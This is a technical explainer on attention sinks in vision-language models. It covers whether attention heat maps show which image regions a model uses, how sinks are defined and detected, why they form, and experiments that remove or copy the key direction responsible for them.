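# Attention Sinks and Positive Attention Dynamics in Vision-Language Models: Does Internal Attention Show Which Parts of an Image Matter?

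## How a vision-language model attends to an image

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The model draws on the image through a mechanism called attention, which gives every patch of the image a numerical weight. Researchers often lay these weights over the picture as a heat map, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, note that this map is "widely read as a record of where the model looks". The map can mislead because a few uninformative patches, called visual attention sinks, can collect much of the weight whatever the question. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Dynamics Matter*, argue that increases in attention from one layer of the model to the next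 still identify the regions that matter.

### From pixels to image tokens

In this section's example, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 receives a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone and the question "What is the woman holding?" Liu, Li and colleagues trained the model only on public data, as described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and it has since become a standard subject for research on attention. It consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

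The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It takes the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each patch becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The patches exchange information over the encoder's 24 layers, so the final vector for the woman's hand may also carry information about the phone and the street behind her. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) caution in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* that in their own experiments, too, the vectors inside an object's bounding box can hold information from outside it. A bright spot on a heat map therefore marks where a vector started, which is usually but not always where its content came from.

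The projector, a small two-layer network, converts the encoder's vectors of 1,024 numbers into the 4,096-number vectors that the language model uses (sizes from *OnceSelect*, 2026). The first LLaVA used a single matrix for this (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The projector learns the conversion from pairs of images and captions while the encoder and the language model stay fixed (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). Each vector it produces is an image token, which represents one patch of the image inside the language model.

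Text also goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the similar model Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the patch vectors enter the language model's context just like the embedding of any other token. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence that starts with a system instruction, continues with the image tokens and ends with the user's question.

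The language model in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer first adds information from other tokens to the hidden state (the attention step), then runs a small network on each token separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next word. It picks a word, appends it to the sequence and starts again.

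A token can receive information only from itself and from tokens before it. Since the photograph comes before the question, the 576 image tokens pass through all 32 layers without receiving any information from the question. Their hidden states would be the same for "What is the woman holding?" and "Is it raining?" The only attention weights on the image that depend on the question are those from the question's tokens and the answer's tokens.

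Newer models keep the three parts but connect them in more complex ways. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one image token, then uses a method called DeepStack to add further encoder features to the image tokens' hidden states in the first three layers of the language model. To test which entry point the answers depend on, Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph for one entry point only. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, between 65% and 74% of answers about the object's colour changed when the new colour entered at the input, and none changed when it entered at the deeper layers. In the original DeepStack model, the figures were 5% and 63%. In models like these, an attention weight shows which image token a text token drew on, but not which of the features stacked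 at that token affected the answer.

### Queries, keys and values

The attention step comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. From every hidden state a layer computes three vectors, using three matrices that the model learned in training. The *query* of one token and the *key* of another serve to score how well the two match. The *value* is what passes between them. For a token *i* that gathers information from tokens *j*:

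$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$ so that high-dimensional vectors do not produce huge scores. The middle formula, the softmax function, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$.

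A layer does all this several times in parallel, each time in a separate unit called a *head*, which has its own matrices. According to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so every token in the prompt has 1,152 separate sets of attention weights.

Softmax makes each set of attention weights sum to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score leaves them unchanged. They therefore can't reflect that all the keys match badly. Even if no token in the sequence is useful to the current one, the head still has to distribute all of its attention among the tokens.

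To see how this affects an attention map, suppose one head scores four image tokens 5, 2, 1 and 1, with text tokens left out for simplicity.

| Image token | Score | Attention weight | Weight with token 1 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.920 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.212 |

The first token takes 92% of the attention. On a colour scale that runs from zero to the maximum, the second token reaches 5% of the range and the last two about 2%, so the map looks like one bright square on a dark field. The second token takes 58% of the attention left over from the first, and 2.7 times as much as the third, but the colour scale hides this difference. The map is fine if the first token covers the phone. But if it covers a blank bit of sky that scores 5 for every question, the only useful ranking is the hidden one among the other three tokens.

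An attention map shows only the weights, not how much each token contributes to the text token's hidden state. In the formula, that contribution is the weight multiplied by the value vector, so a token with 92% of the attention changes the hidden state very little if its value vector is close to zero.

### From weights to a heat map

Researchers can draw an attention map for LLaVA-1.5 by taking the weights that one text token gives to the 576 image tokens in one head, arranging them in a 24 × 24 grid and stretching the grid over the photograph. Each text token has a separate map in every head, which makes far too many to publish, so almost everyone publishes summaries instead. Readers can seldom tell from the picture how a summary was made.

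Zhang and colleagues average over all heads of a layer and over all tokens of the question, then divide by the total that the image receives:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i\in Q}\alpha^{h}_{ij},\qquad r_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_{m\in I}a_m}$$

Here *H* is the number of heads, *Q* the set of question tokens and *I* the set of image tokens. Dividing by the image's total attention makes maps easy to compare, but the map no longer shows how much of the text's attention went to the image. For example, an image token with 2% of the attention gets a value of 0.20 if the image as a whole received 10%, but only 0.04 if it received 50%.

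*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) gives reason to doubt that attention heads do similar work, which averaging over them assumes. In tasks where a model must put a box around the object that a phrase describes, attention averaged over all heads concentrated on the right object in the examples shown, as did attention averaged over just 20 selected heads. When those 20 were left out, attention on the object vanished and the predicted box landed in the wrong place. A few heads can therefore produce the whole visible pattern, and in another model or task, averaging them with the remaining heads might hide it.

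An attention map also depends on which text token's weights one reads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages over the text tokens and lists several studies that do something similar. But a token receives information only from earlier ones, so the hidden state of "What" in "What is the woman holding?" contains nothing about a woman or about holding, yet its weights count equally in the average. *DEX-AR* (2026) instead reads the weights at the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. This seems better for explaining a particular word, though it gives a new map for each word in a long caption.

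An attention map also depends on the choice of layer. Lyu and colleagues compare maps from single layers with an average over layers. Both show static attention, meaning how much weight an image token has, but not how that weight changes from one layer to the next.

### Object hallucination and its two standard tests

Much of the interest in these maps comes from a practical problem called object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a photograph like the one above. A captioning system named Neural Baby Talk produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench in the photograph.

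Their measure, CHAIR, comes in two forms. The per-sentence score is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and the per-object score is the share of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned. Lower scores are better. The bench caption mentions three objects, one of them hallucinated, so it scores 1.00 per sentence and 0.33 per object. A second system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores zero on both. Together, the two captions have a per-sentence score of 1 in 2, or 50%, and a per-object score of 1 in 5, or 20%. The scoring program covers 80 kinds of object from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and uses a list of synonyms to match words such as "player" to "person".

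*Focus Matters* (2026) describes the current routine for CHAIR, which measures how often a model's captions mention objects that aren't in the image. The model captions 500 MSCOCO images with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." LLaVA-1.5 does badly on CHAIR. Lyu and colleagues report that 55.1% of its captions, capped at 128 tokens, contained a hallucinated object, and that 16.4% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated.

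CHAIR scores favour short captions. When Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the first LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 and the per-sentence score from 32.7% to 62.7%. A method that only makes a model say less will therefore appear to reduce hallucination, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends also reporting F1, which penalises omissions too. CHAIR's word matching is also crude. In an example from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, and CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It also misses a real hallucination, when a caption mentions a second person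 in a picture that has only one.

Li and colleagues built POPE to avoid parsing captions. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a bench in the image?", with six for each of 500 images. Half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects, which are chosen in three ways. *Random* questions use objects picked by chance, *popular* questions use the most frequent objects in the whole dataset, and *adversarial* questions use the objects that most often appear together with those in the image. For the image of the woman on the phone, the absent objects might be a zebra, a chair and a handbag, respectively.

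Suppose a model confirms all three objects that are present, correctly denies two that are absent, and wrongly confirms a bench. Its accuracy is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are right, is 3 out of 4. Its recall, the share of present objects it confirms, is 3 out of 3. F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$ and comes to 0.86. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 0.67, so a model can reach an F1 in the high sixties without distinguishing present objects from absent ones. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original test, had exactly this accuracy and F1 on the popular and adversarial questions.

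LLaVA-1.5 does much better. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model on random, popular and adversarial questions. Lyu and colleagues report 85.0, 82.3 and 78.3 for the unmodified model. The gap, nearly six points on the adversarial questions, may come from differences in how the two groups generated the answers, so it is safest to compare scores within one paper.

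POPE's labels also contain errors, so a one-point gain near the top of the scale is weak evidence of improvement. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the benchmark's images and found that the ranking of models shifted notably. *DASH* (2025) re-examined images on which current models still wrongly answered "yes", judged 22.6% of them ambiguous, and concluded from the amount of label noise that POPE is saturated.

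### Does the map show what the model used?

CHAIR and POPE check a model's words against the objects in an image. A model can do well on both by guessing correctly, wherever its attention falls, so testing whether its attention map identifies the parts of the image that matter requires a separate test.

The dispute is older than vision-language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that one can often replace a text model's learned attention weights with very different ones and get an equivalent prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines an explanation, and that the substitute weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Part of the disagreement goes away if we define an image region as "used" when removing it changes the model's answer.

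*AnswerMap* (2026) applies this test, with Qwen3-VL-4B as its main model. It takes questions that the model answers correctly, greys out the eighth of the image with the highest values on a map, and asks again. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, greying out the most-attended region changed 19% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random region of the same size. Another map was made by showing the model strips of the image one at a time and asking whether each contains what the question is about. Greying out the regions that this map rated highest changed 53% of the answers. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, greying out the most-attended region changed fewer answers (3.0%) than greying out a random one (4.5%).

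Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points. Yet the sharpness of the attention map had a correlation of only 0.001 with whether the answer was correct. The attended patches therefore contain information the models use, but a sharp attention map does not indicate that the answer is correct.

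The *AnswerMap* comparison tested unmodified attention maps, which still included any tokens that draw weight regardless of the question, such as token 1 in the four-token example. Would the maps show what the model used if such tokens were identified and excluded, or if the weights were read in a way that these tokens do not distort?

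## What a visual attention sink is and how to recognise one

A visual attention sink is an image token that draws attention whatever the question. Kang and colleagues drew LLaVA-1.5's attention map for one word at a time and found that a few image tokens lit up for every word. In one photograph, the maps for "knife" and "cup" had bright squares in the same places, and those squares covered neither object. Kang and colleagues named these tokens after a known pattern in language models, in which a few text tokens with little meaning, called text sinks, receive much of the attention. Text sinks usually include the first token in the prompt.

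Visual attention sinks are somewhat more likely than other image tokens to lie in the background, but most image tokens lie there anyway, so location alone can't identify a sink. On Pascal-VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5 were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% for sinks and 69% for randomly chosen tokens.

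Researchers have since proposed several definitions that do not select the same tokens. Some use only the values in a token's internal representation, while others use the attention the token receives.

### Definitions based on the token's own numbers

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Kang and colleagues noticed that in sinks the numbers at positions 1415 and 2533 are enormous, and that the text sink at the start of the prompt has its extreme values at the same two positions. An extreme value of this sort is called a massive activation. They turned the observation into a score, the sink-dimension value:

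$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in D_{\text{sink}}}\frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D}x[d']^2}}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the list and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of special positions. The denominator is the root mean square, roughly the typical size of a number in the list. An image token counts as a sink at a given layer if its score is at least 20, which means the number in at least one of the two special positions must be at least 20 times the typical size. At that threshold, a single position accounts for nearly 10% of the vector's squared length (400/4,096), compared with 0.02% if the squared length were spread evenly.

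The positions depend on the language model inside the system. They are 1415 and 2533 for LLaMA-2-7B, on which LLaVA-1.5-7B is built, and 458 and 2570 for Qwen2-VL-7B. InternVL2-8B has only one, 3584. To apply the rule to a new model, one first has to find its positions and may also have to adjust the threshold. Kang and colleagues use a threshold of 20 for every model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 25, 5 and 4 for three other models.

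This formula does not include attention, so some tokens pass the threshold even though they receive little of it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and ignore these tokens, reasoning that a token with a small attention weight contributes little.

Luo and colleagues look for sinks earlier, in the vision encoder, where they measure each patch vector's norm (its length). In LLaVA-1.5-7B most norms are below 60, but three to five patches per image exceed 100, the cut-off for an encoder sink. When they trained two small models of their own with cut-offs from 80 to 120, scores on a general benchmark changed by less than 0.2%. The cut-off still depends on the model, and they use 120 for two versions of TinyLLaVA and 35 for InternVL2.5-4B.

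Encoder sinks are largely different tokens from the sinks that Kang and colleagues identify. Inside LLaVA's language model, encoder sinks have extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which the sink-dimension rule does not check. The two kinds receive about the same amount of attention, averaging 1.13% for an encoder sink and 1.27% for a sink that arises in the language model, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. A researcher who uses only one of the rules will therefore leave some strong sinks in the attention map.

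Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, include both kinds of sink and separate them by origin. They identify encoder sinks once, just before the projector, and keep that set fixed. A language-model sink is an image token that was not a sink when it left the encoder but crosses a sink-dimension threshold at a later layer, so this set can change from layer to layer. Their definition of an encoder sink differs slightly from the norm-based one, because they look for a spike at one position in the vector (650 in LLaVA's CLIP encoder) instead of using the norm of the whole vector.

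Chen and colleagues found sinks that the sink-dimension rule misses. They used the logit lens, which passes a hidden state through the model's output layer to see which words score highest. For a token on a phone, the top-scoring word changes over the layers from nonsense to "phone". For certain background tokens, which they call inert tokens, it remains the same meaningless word, such as "kwiet", layer after layer. In a photograph of a man at a dining table, five of the ten most-attended image tokens were persistent sinks, and two of the five had no spike at position 1415 or 2533.

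The two rules were compared on the image tokens that were among the ten most attended at each of the first five steps of a caption. The sink-dimension rule found 62% of these tokens and the inert-token rule found 87%. But only 23% of the tokens flagged by the sink-dimension rule, and 28% of those flagged by the inert-token rule, were in this set. The set is an imperfect standard because it would also include the tokens of any object that the model attends to throughout the opening of a caption, and a good sink detector should leave those out.

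### Definitions based on attention

Zhang and colleagues define a visual attention sink as an image token that lies outside the target box and receives at least 100 times the uniform share of attention. The uniform share is $1/n$, which is what each token would get if the model spread its attention evenly over $n$ image tokens. The target box is a rectangle that human annotators have drawn around the object in question.

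The threshold of 100 times uniform attention is harder to reach when an image has fewer tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576, a sink would need 17% of all the attention on the image, so there could never be more than five. Qwen3-VL uses roughly 3,300 tokens per image in their main experiment, so a sink needs only 3%. By Luo and colleagues' averages, LLaVA's sinks get seven to eight times the attention of an ordinary token, which is far below the threshold, although particular layers may come closer. LLaVA, the model in which Kang and colleagues first described visual attention sinks, might therefore have hardly any by this definition.

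The target box is a more basic problem because it assumes we already know which part of the image is relevant, which is what the attention map was supposed to show. Dropping the box doesn't work either, because the definition would then label the model's attention to the right object as a sink. In the upper half of InternVL3-8B's layers, 85% of the image tokens with attention above 100 times the uniform level were inside the target box.

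In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) identify sinks without a bounding box. They show a model the same image with different prompts and take the 5% of image tokens that receive the most attention at each layer. They then measure how much these sets overlap using intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In early and late layers, the sets stay nearly the same across prompts, and Song and Yoo call the regions these tokens cover prompt-invariant sinks. The sets in the middle layers change with the prompt.

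This measure is more informative about a layer than about any one token. Five percent of LLaVA's 576 tokens is 29, so every layer has 29 "sinks" by definition, even when nothing unusual is happening. Suppose a layer has four true sinks that stay the same across prompts, while its other 25 top tokens change completely. The IoU is then 4/54, or 7%, so the layer looks responsive to the prompt even if the four sinks receive most of the attention. A high overlap therefore shows that a layer's attention is stable, but a low overlap doesn't rule out sinks.

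### How common sinks are

Most of this work began with LLaVA-1.5, so it was unclear whether other models behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues examined ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. Their main test set was V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs. Its target boxes cover 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. They repeated the measurements on HR-Bench, which has even larger images but no boxes, so they relied on the 100-times threshold alone.

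For each layer, they added up the share of the image's attention that went to sinks. They reported the layer with the largest share, excluding the first quarter of the layers, where attention rarely lands on the target. They call a model sink-bearing if sinks receive more than 15% of the image's attention at that peak layer.

| Model | Sinks per image | Share of the image's attention at the peak layer |
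|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.6 | 81% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.9 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.4 | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.4 | 2% |

Seven of the ten models have attention sinks, and in six of them, one to five of the thousand or more image tokens receive most of the attention on the image. A raw attention map from a layer with sinks is nearly useless for locating the target. In six of the seven models, the most-attended token at the peak layer never fell inside the target box. In the seventh, InternVL3.5-8B, it did for 14% of the images. InternVL3-8B has almost no sink attention to remove at its peak layer. It has the same vision encoder as InternVL3.5-8B but a different language model, which hints that these sinks depend on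 the language model.

These are peak values, and the typical layer has less. The division into two groups also depends somewhat on the benchmark. On HR-Bench, the sinks in Qwen3-VL-2B receive 17% to 20% of the image's attention, which would put the model in the sink-bearing group.

### Six ways to detect a sink without a box

A practical detector has to work from the token alone, because ordinary photographs come without target boxes. Zhang and colleagues compared six candidate detectors at each model's peak layer, using their attention-based definition as the standard. Two compare an image token's key with the key of the text sink, which the researchers identify as the text token that receives the most attention from the question. The reasoning is that a text sink attracts nearly every query, so an image token with a similar key should too.

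The simpler version is the ordinary cosine similarity between the two keys. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The centred version first subtracts the average image key $\bar k$ from both:

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_{t^*}-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\;\lVert k_{t^*}-\bar k\rVert}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$ and $k_{t^*}$ is the key of the text sink. The result is averaged over the heads' keys. Subtracting the average image key matters because image keys can share a large component. For example, suppose keys have only two numbers, the average image key is (10, 0) and the text-sink key is (10, 5). Image tokens with keys (11, 0) and (10, 0.5) then have cosines of 0.89 and 0.92 with the text sink before centring, and 0 and 1 after.

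The other four candidates are the norm of the hidden state, the norm of the value vector, the norm of the key, and how much a token's attention scores vary across the words of the question. For the last three, a low number is supposed to indicate a sink.

Zhang and colleagues scored each candidate by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability, given here as a percentage, that a randomly chosen sink ranks above a randomly chosen other token. A perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 50. Below 50, sinks tend to rank below other tokens.

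| Feature | Mean AUC, seven sink-bearing models | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Centred key cosine | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Ordinary key cosine | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Hidden-state norm (high) | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Variation of scores (low) | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Key norm (low) | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Value norm (low) | 72.0 | 8.0 |

The centred cosine is clearly the best measure for recognising sinks, but its advantage over the hidden-state norm comes entirely from Gemma-4. In the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral models that have sinks, the norm also has an AUC of at least 99. It fails in Gemma-4 because the sinks in most layers have hidden states of fairly ordinary size. In those layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, and the question cannot reach the text sink.

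Zhang and colleagues represent Kang and colleagues' rule by the norm of the whole hidden state, whereas the rule's sink-dimension value is calculated from one or two positions in that state, divided by its overall size. A token could score high on one measure and low on the other, so this result is not quite a test of the rule. It does show that a token can be a sink without a large hidden state. It is still unclear how well the sink-dimension value would identify sinks in these ten models.

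AUC also makes a detector look better than it is when sinks are rare. With 3,300 image tokens and an AUC of 99, about 33 ordinary tokens can still rank above the typical sink. Zhang and colleagues therefore also took as many top-ranked tokens as the image had sinks and measured what share of them were sinks. For the centred cosine, the share was 99% in Qwen3-VL-8B, 61% in Gemma-4-12B and only 7% in Gemma-4-E2B. The cosine can therefore be used to identify individual sinks in most of these models, but in Gemma-4 it does little more than narrow down the candidates.

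The practical test flags every image token with a centred cosine above 0.5. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this catches about seven tokens per image, of which four are sinks by the attention-based definition. The other three receive 10 to 100 times the uniform share of attention, and their keys align with the text sink as closely as those of the four sinks. It seems more sensible to call these three weak sinks than false alarms, because 100 times the uniform share is not a special threshold.

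### Hard cases

Suppose the question about the photograph of the woman on the phone is "Is it raining?", and the evidence is the sky, which fills much of the picture. One sky token is a sink. Its hidden state and key do not depend on the question, so the sink-dimension value, the encoder norm and the key cosine flag it both for this question and for "What is the woman holding?" Under the attention-based definition, the token is a sink when the target box surrounds the phone but not when it surrounds the sky, even if its attention is unchanged. V\* can't reveal this conflict because its targets are tiny.

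The first verdict is more useful because a token can be a sink whether or not its region matters. If a sink is in the sky, its attention weight doesn't show whether the sky is relevant, but the weights of the other sky tokens still can. Those weights are also unlikely to be high enough for the tokens to be mistaken for sinks. If the sky covers 230 of 576 tokens and takes all the attention evenly, each sky token gets only 2.5 times the uniform share.

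Conversely, a salient object can be mistaken for a sink. If a model attends to a face in the centre of a picture under every prompt, Song and Yoo's overlap would count the face as prompt-invariant, and the attention-based definition could count it as a sink whenever the question concerns something else. Changing the question doesn't settle whether it is one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the V\* questions with a generic prompt, the sets of late-layer sinks barely changed, with an IoU of 0.73 to 0.92, but attention to a face might be just as stable. The token's key is more informative. In the sink-bearing models apart from Gemma-4, sinks have a median centred cosine of 0.95 to 1.00, while tokens on the target object stay near 0. A token that receives stable attention but has an unremarkable key probably receives that attention because of its content.

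Some tokens are sinks only in certain layers. In LLaVA-1.5, the massive activations appear at layer 2 and the sinks last until the end. In the larger Qwen3-VL models, the sinks appear about halfway through and collapse in the last layer, while Pixtral has a single sink at a fixed grid position in all but the first few layers. The encoder norm cannot capture these differences because it classifies each token only once for the whole model.

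The cosine between an image token's key and the text sink's key is better understood as a very good detector of visual attention sinks than as their definition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a visual attention sink is an image token whose key aligns with that of the text sink, but one image token in InternVL3.5-2B attracts attention as a sink does without this alignment. It exceeds 100 times the uniform share at layer 7, takes the same share on every dataset, and is back to normal at layer 8, yet its centred cosine with the text sink is −0.03. Some early-layer sinks in Gemma-4 are also only weakly aligned.

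The layer at which a token becomes a sink matters for any method that measures changes in attention and not just its level. If a token becomes a sink halfway through the model, the attention it receives rises steeply at that layer, as it might for a token on the relevant object.

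## Why image tokens become sinks

An attention head must distribute all of its attention, but it can still do almost nothing if most of that attention goes to a token that contributes little. Such a token needs a key that scores highly with nearly every query, so that it receives attention by default, and a small value vector, so that this attention hardly changes the hidden state. Suppose a token receives 90% of a head's attention and its value vector is a twentieth of the usual length. It then contributes a vector 0.045 times the usual length to the head's output. If the other tokens have value vectors of the usual length, together they contribute at most 0.1 times that length, so the output is small whatever they contain.

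In a language model, the text sink at the start of the prompt usually serves this purpose. The best-supported explanation of visual attention sinks is that, partway through the model, some image tokens acquire a key similar to the text sink's and then attract attention for the same reason.

### How a token gets such a key

Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work. Xiao and colleagues described text sinks in 2023. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported that these tokens carry massive activations, and Darcet and colleagues found a counterpart in vision encoders, where a few patches with very large norms draw much of the attention. In 2025, Gu and colleagues argued that a text sink's key acts as a bias, raising the token's score whatever the query.

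The sink is usually the first token. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, attribute this to the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, while later tokens receive an average of several value vectors. To test whether this matters, they made the 16th token in five text-only models attend only to itself. They counted the heads, across all layers, in which that token received more than 30% of the attention on average. The share of such heads rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B.

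The trigger seems to be the unmixed value rather than a token attending only to itself. When a sequence repeats one word, every token attends to several others, but the average of their identical values is still that one value. In such sequences, Llama-3.2-3B produced massive activations at every position. When Kiya and colleagues inserted one different word, the activations appeared only before it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently.

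*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the next steps in Llama-2-7B. Averaging many different vectors evens out their values, so the first token's unaveraged output has an unusually high variance. After the attention step adds this output to the hidden state, a few neurons in the small network that follows respond strongly to it and produce extreme values in a few dimensions. The next layer rescales the hidden state before computing queries and keys, but the extreme values still dominate and push the token's key in a nearly fixed direction. Increasing the hidden state's magnitude alone did not produce a sink.

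Image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 can go through the later part of this process. Choi and colleagues report that some image tokens share extreme values with the text sink in dimensions 1415 and 2533, that small networks in early layers write these values, and that later layers carry them forward. A token's key is its rescaled hidden state multiplied by a matrix. If the same two dimensions dominate two tokens' hidden states, with the same signs and similar proportions, their keys will be nearly parallel, even if one token is a start marker and the other represents a patch of sky.

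It is less clear why one patch of sky becomes a sink and its neighbour does not. An image token can attend to all the text and image tokens before it, so its position doesn't force it to have an unmixed value. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a sequence form in the same way as the first-token sink. Massive activations aren't strictly necessary either, because in Gemma-4's later layers even sinks with hidden states of ordinary size have keys that point partly in the same direction as the text sink's key.

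### Removing the key direction and copying it

To test whether key direction causes attention or only correlates with it, Zhang and colleagues edited the keys. They used 20 V\* images and the peak layer of each of four models in which every token can attend to the text sink. Let $\hat u$ be the text sink's key divided by its length. In one experiment, they removed each sink key's component along $\hat u$ or, for comparison, along a random direction. In the other, they picked eight random image tokens, which together received almost no attention, and replaced their keys with the text sink's key or with a random key of the same length.

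| Model | Sinks' share of the image's attention | After removing $\hat u$ | After removing a random direction | Share of eight random tokens with the text sink's key | With a random key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 0% | 66% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 0% | 74% | 95% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 0% | 35% | 96% | 9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 25% | 49% | 91% | 64% |
| Pixtral-12B, corrected | 49% | 0% | 49% | 91% | 1% |

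In the three models built on Qwen3, removing the direction eliminates the sinks, and inserting it into arbitrary patches creates new ones.

The same explanation holds for Pixtral, although its sink keeps half its share and even random keys attract 64% of the attention. These results arise because ordinary image keys in Pixtral point away from the text sink's key. If the text-sink direction contributes −6 to an ordinary image token's score and +4 to a sink's, setting the sink's contribution to zero still leaves it 6 points above the others. With everything else equal, it then gets $e^6$, or about 400, times the attention of each. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that zero is unusual in Pixtral by applying the same removal to random non-sink tokens, whose share rose from nothing to 56%. When they instead moved the sink's component to the median of all image keys, the sink's share fell to zero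 (last row of the table).

The general key edit therefore uses the median:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\Big(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname*{median}_{m\in I}\,(k_m\cdot\hat u)\Big)\,\hat u$$

The bracket measures how far image token $j$ stands out from a typical image token along the text-sink direction, and the edit subtracts that amount from the token's key. It does not change the queries, the values or the rest of the key. Zhang and colleagues apply the edit at every layer to each image token above their centred-cosine threshold of 0.5. They skip a layer if more than 2% of its image tokens pass that threshold, because they reason that the whole image then shares the alignment, not just a few sinks.

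The edit can also create a sink. In layer 2 of Qwen3-VL-2B, some tokens with only a small component along $\hat u$ passed the threshold, and moving them to the median created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited in small models.

In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a sink's key or its value attracts attention. They gave a text token from the fixed template before the image either the text sink's key or its value, and stopped other tokens from attending to the original sink. Copying the key raised the token's share of attention from about 0.1% to 76% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.06% to between 42% and 47% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share reached only 3% to 5%. Copying the value had almost no effect on attention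 in any of the four models.

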